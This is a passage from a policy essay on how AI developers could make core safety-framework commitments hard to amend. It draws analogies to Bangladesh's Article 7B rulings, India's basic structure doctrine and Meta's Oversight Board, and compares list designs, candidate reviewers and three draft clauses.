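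By then an uprising had driven Hasina from office, and a group of citizens had challenged the whole 2011 amendment. In *Dr. Badiul Alam Majumdar & ors Vs. Government of Bangladesh & ors* (2025), decided on 17 December 2024, two High Court Division judges declared Article 7B void because it contradicted the sovereignty of the people in Article 7 and took away the next Parliament's power to amend. They also struck down Article 7A, which made it sedition to subvert citizens' confidence in the constitution. They reaffirmed the basic structure doctrine and left most of the amendment's other changes to Parliament.

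On 9 July 2026 the upper chamber, the Appellate Division, dismissed the appeals, as Prothom Alo's *SC verdict upholds reinstatement of caretaker govt and referendum provisions* reported. Article 7B therefore stays void, and Bangladesh again relies on an implied core. The ruling is less informative than it might look, because each of the three short judgments read only "Appeal is dismissed", according to Bonik Barta's *SC upholds ruling restoring caretaker govt provisions, referendums*. It also seems that nobody argued for keeping the clause. Bangla Mirror's *Appellate Division upholds HC verdict restoring caretaker govt, referendum in constitution* (2026) records that the appellants wanted the judges to annul the entire amendment, and those who wrote the clause had lost power two years earlier. A case note in the Dhaka Law Review mentions critics who thought the judges should not have struck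 down all of Articles 7A and 7B.

The reasoning is partly sound. Parliament holds a delegated power. In Minerva Mills, India's judges had stopped a parliament from using such a power to make itself unlimited, and the Bangladeshi judges stopped one from using it to bind its successors. For a company, this is a warning about when to adopt an unamendable core. If Anthropic's Board added one to version 3.5 of its policy by the ordinary procedure, a later Board could fairly ask why the earlier Board had more authority than it does. A core would have a stronger claim to bind later Boards if it were in the first version, or if a second body adopted it along with the Board.

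Another part of the judgment is hard to reconcile with this. The High Court Division held that the caretaker government system, under which a neutral administration ran the country during elections, had become part of the basic structure in 1996. Parliament had also introduced that system by amendment, though with the agreement of the major parties. So an amendment can enter the core if judges later decide that the people wanted it, even though Parliament cannot add to the core by declaring something unamendable. In 2011, within 14 years of this judgment, the Appellate Division of the same Supreme Court had held by four votes to three that the system violated the basic structure.

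### Five ways to write a mixed core

A developer can combine a written list with a reviewer in several ways, each of which has one main weakness.

The simplest combination is a **closed list** that a reviewer may interpret but not extend. Its weakness is that it can leave out something important. Drafters who worry about this tend to include everything that might matter, much as Article 7B does, and the company can then no longer fix a clumsy sentence.

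An **open list** names examples and lets the reviewer add others. Reviewers tend to rely mainly on the open-ended wording, as happened in Bangladesh in the case about removing judges, and readers can know in advance only the items the list names. Drafters can reduce this problem by limiting what the reviewer may add. The phrase "and any other basic commitment" leaves almost everything to judgement, whereas "and any other provision without which nobody could check whether the company keeps a listed commitment" would cover little beyond outside testing, changelogs and named decision-makers.

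In a third design, a reviewer tests each revision against a statement of purposes at the start of the framework, and no particular provision is protected. This design adapts best to new knowledge, but a developer can nearly always argue that its revision serves the purpose. Anthropic argued this when it dropped its pause commitment. If a reviewer's only standard had been "reduce catastrophic risk," the reviewer would have had to judge Anthropic's forecast of what would happen if it paused alone.

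A list could also **lapse unless renewed**. Canada's Charter of Rights applies this rule to exceptions rather than protections. A legislature may override certain rights, but the override expires after five years unless the legislature re-enacts it. A list that lapsed would answer Jefferson's complaint that the dead bind the living, and a company might promise more if it knew the promise would end. But the list could disappear through inaction, at a time unrelated to safety. Suppose Anthropic had protected its pause commitment for three years from September 2023. The protection would have lasted seven months beyond the date when the commitment was actually deleted. It would then have expired in September 2026, a bad time to lose a promise to pause, because OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical cyber level that month. A shorter term with a public vote on a fixed date would help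 a little.

The last design starts with a short list and adds the reviewer's findings to it. If the reviewer decides that outside testing is basic, outside testing becomes an item on the list that anyone can look up. Each ruling therefore makes it clearer which commitments cannot be amended, something India's judges have not achieved in half a century. But the list grows only when disputes arise, and a company that revises its framework two or three times a year may produce very few. The reviewer also decides what is added, so the developer ends up bound by items it never agreed to. To limit this, a framework could let a body that the Board does not control strike out a finding within, say, six months.

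Another option is a referendum, which Bangladesh's constitution required between 1979 and 2011 before certain amendments could take effect, including amendments to the Preamble. The journal article *Amendment Power in Bangladesh* (2020) criticizes both parts of Article 7B, the wide list and the vague reference to basic structure, and proposes a reformed referendum as a middle course between them. The 2024 judgment restored the old requirement. A company cannot hold a referendum of the people its models might harm, so the nearest equivalent is to require the consent of a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The core would then be very hard to amend rather than unamendable, but the company would be less likely to have to choose between a bad rule and abandoning its framework.

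### Who could review

All five designs need a reviewer who is independent of the developer, can see what it is doing, and has authority to decide what the framework means. The table compares four candidates that exist or a company has promised.

| Candidate | Independence | Access | Authority to interpret the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | High, as part of the European Commission | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Applies the AI Act and the Code of Practice, not the company's earlier promises |
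| California's attorney general | High, as an elected official | Can subpoena records once there is a suspicion | Can go to court over a developer's failure to follow its own framework |
| Annual third-party review in Anthropic's policy | Limited, since the company commissions it | Good, but once a year | Checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures |
| Embedded evaluators | Unsettled, and depends on who pays and dismisses them | Potentially the best, similar to an employee's | None that either company has announced |

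The AI Office has the strongest powers. It can order a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office judges a framework against European law, so if Anthropic replaced a strong promise with a weaker one that still satisfied the Code, it would have no grounds to object. It could enforce a developer's own list only if a future version of the Code required signatories to keep the commitments they list as permanent.

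California's attorney general is the only candidate whose job already includes deciding what a developer's own words require, because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their frameworks. A judge would make the final decision, as in a constitutional case. The attorney general could act against a narrow reading, such as OpenAI's reading of its safeguards table, but once a developer has properly revised the text, it has to follow only the new text. A reviewer of revisions has nearly the opposite limitation, so the two roles would fit together well. But both would be slow, because a court would rule long after the model was in use.

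Anthropic's compliance reviewer would be the easiest to convert, since it already reads the policy line by line. The Board would need only an afternoon to add a sentence asking the reviewer to rule on each revision. The difficulty is that the Board could remove the sentence just as quickly.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to match it. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called at the end of November for legislation that would go further, with evaluators who have employee-like access, mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and regulators who could block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Evaluators with that access could see a new threshold being drafted, which would deal with the silent changes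 that Zhu counted.

Evaluators who work inside a company may lose their independence. American regulators have long stationed examiners permanently in the largest banks, and a 2009 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that these examiners had become too deferential to the banks. In Amodei's account, the evaluators assess whether safety practices and risk controls are adequate. An evaluator might honestly conclude that a weaker framework was still adequate without considering whether the company had broken a permanent promise. The regulators in his proposal would also judge risk rather than whether companies had kept their promises.

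A panel could give evidence from embedded evaluators to a separate group that decides, and that group would need a voting rule. Judges adopted the Indian doctrine by seven votes to six and decided the Bangladeshi caretaker case by four to three, and Tiwari argues that a simple majority of judges should not be able to undo what a supermajority of legislators has done. That argument applies poorly to AI developers. Anthropic's Board has no electorate, and if annulling a revision took two thirds of the group, a company would need only a minority of sympathetic members to weaken any commitment it liked. A framework could instead require a two-thirds vote to approve any revision that loosens a listed item.

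### Meta's Oversight Board

One technology company has already created an outside body to interpret its rules. Facebook, now Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board began taking cases in October 2020. Its members review individual decisions to remove or keep content, using Meta's content policies, its stated values (such as voice, safety, privacy and dignity) and international human rights norms. Meta has to carry out a ruling on a particular post or account unless that would break the law. It also has to respond to the Board's broader policy recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

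Meta took steps to make its Oversight Board independent. It put an initial $130 million into a trust that pays the members, and the trustees may not remove members because of how they voted. Meta also cannot amend the Board's charter without the agreement of the trustees and a majority of the Board. This amendment rule is closer to a protected core than anything in the AI companies' frameworks.

The Board has used this position to interpret Meta's rules against the company. In one of its first cases, Instagram had removed a Brazilian post that showed symptoms of breast cancer. Facebook restored the post after the Board took up the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board decided the case anyway, as a reviewer should when a company makes a last-minute change. In May 2021, the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US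 Capitol. But it rejected the "indefinite" length because Facebook's rules contained no such penalty, and it gave the company six months to choose a penalty that they did contain. Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

In the Trump case, Meta's Oversight Board put 46 questions to Facebook, which declined to answer seven of them. The Board also cannot block changes to Meta's rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its policy on hateful conduct. In April the Board criticised the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess their effect on human rights, but it had no power to suspend them. That may be acceptable for content moderation, since Meta's users can see many of the effects for themselves. The reviewer of a safety framework would need the power to suspend revisions, because its job would be to judge them.

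### One commitment in three drafts

The following comparison is original analysis by analogy. No developer has adopted any of these drafts, and no reviewer has ruled on them. They all try to protect the same thing, the promise not to go ahead with a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. As an item on a closed list it might read:

> No revision may remove this commitment: the company does not continue to develop or release a model that has reached a capability threshold until the safeguards required for that threshold are in place.

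As an implied principle, the promise would not appear in the protective clause at all. The company could use the clause drafted above on the Indian model, which only forbids it to abandon the framework's basic structure. The reviewer would have to find the promise in the way thresholds, evaluations and safeguards fit together, and would probably state it as "precautions must keep pace with danger". A combined draft could take the sentence from the closed list and surround it with tests for a reviewer to apply:

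> (1) The company does not continue to develop or release a model that has reached a capability threshold until the safeguards required for that threshold are in place. No revision may remove this commitment. (2) A revision that makes a threshold harder to reach or weakens a required safeguard takes effect only if the reviewer finds, from evidence the company provides, that the company's precautions will still keep pace with the danger of its models. (3) Where a provision has two reasonable readings, the company follows the stricter one until the reviewer decides. (4) The company may add safeguards without approval.

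Four changes that developers have actually made give the drafts something to work on.

| Change | Closed list | Implied principle | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its pause commitment (February 2026) | Blocked, because the company deletes a listed item | Uncertain. The framework keeps thresholds and safeguards, but little stops the company when safeguards fall short | Blocked under (1) |
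| OpenAI reads its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex narrowly (February 2026) | Not caught, because the text does not change | Not caught, for the same reason | Caught under (3). OpenAI adds the safeguards or asks for a ruling first |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" and "Can or" from its AI research threshold (September 2025) | Allowed, because the listed sentence is intact | Probably allowed as a detail, unless the reviewer asks what still limits the company's discretion | Held up under (2) until the company produces evidence |
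| OpenAI extends monitoring and strengthens its sandboxes (after July 2026) | Allowed | Allowed, though the new safeguards may later count as basic | Allowed under (4) |

The closed list stops only the one open deletion. The implied principle does no better on these cases and is less certain on the pause, where certainty would matter most to people relying on the promise.

Combining a written list with a reviewer catches more, but a different clause is responsible in each case. In the Codex case it is the rule about stricter readings, which a drafter could just as easily attach to a closed list. For the research threshold it is the burden of proof. Google DeepMind might have met that burden for the number, which was only an example, but it would have had a harder time explaining why a model that *can* double the pace of research should not count until someone has used it to do so.

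OpenAI's added safeguards look like the easy case. Clause (4) is there because of Bangladesh, since a core that barred revision "by way of insertion" would have stopped OpenAI from writing continuous monitoring into a protected section. Even with clause (4), a developer could loosen one commitment and tighten another in the same revision, then call the whole thing an improvement. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the July incident, and a reviewer would have to go through a rewrite like that commitment by commitment before deciding which clause applied to each.

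The combination handles the hardest case no better than the closed list. It would have kept Anthropic's promise to pause in force in February 2026, whether or not Karnofsky was right that a pause would have to last for years. Clause (2) gives the reviewer some discretion over thresholds and safeguards but none over the promise itself. A drafter could extend that discretion to clause (1), and the reviewer would have to decide whether one company pausing alone makes the world safer. Alternatively, the drafter could let the Trust, or a similar body, release the company from the promise after public notice.

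The combined draft was also written with the four cases in view, so its performance on them should be discounted. A fairer test is a change it was not designed for. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to leave out some insiders. The closed list would have allowed this. A reviewer looking for an implied principle would probably have allowed it too, as a small correction to a long document. Clause (2) of the combined draft would have applied because the company was weakening a required safeguard, and Anthropic would have had to show that its precautions were still adequate to the model's dangers without covering those insiders. It might well have succeeded, since few organisations can defend themselves against their own most trusted staff. But it would have had to convince someone with access to the facts, including the number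 of employees involved, and the release would have had to wait for that person's decision.
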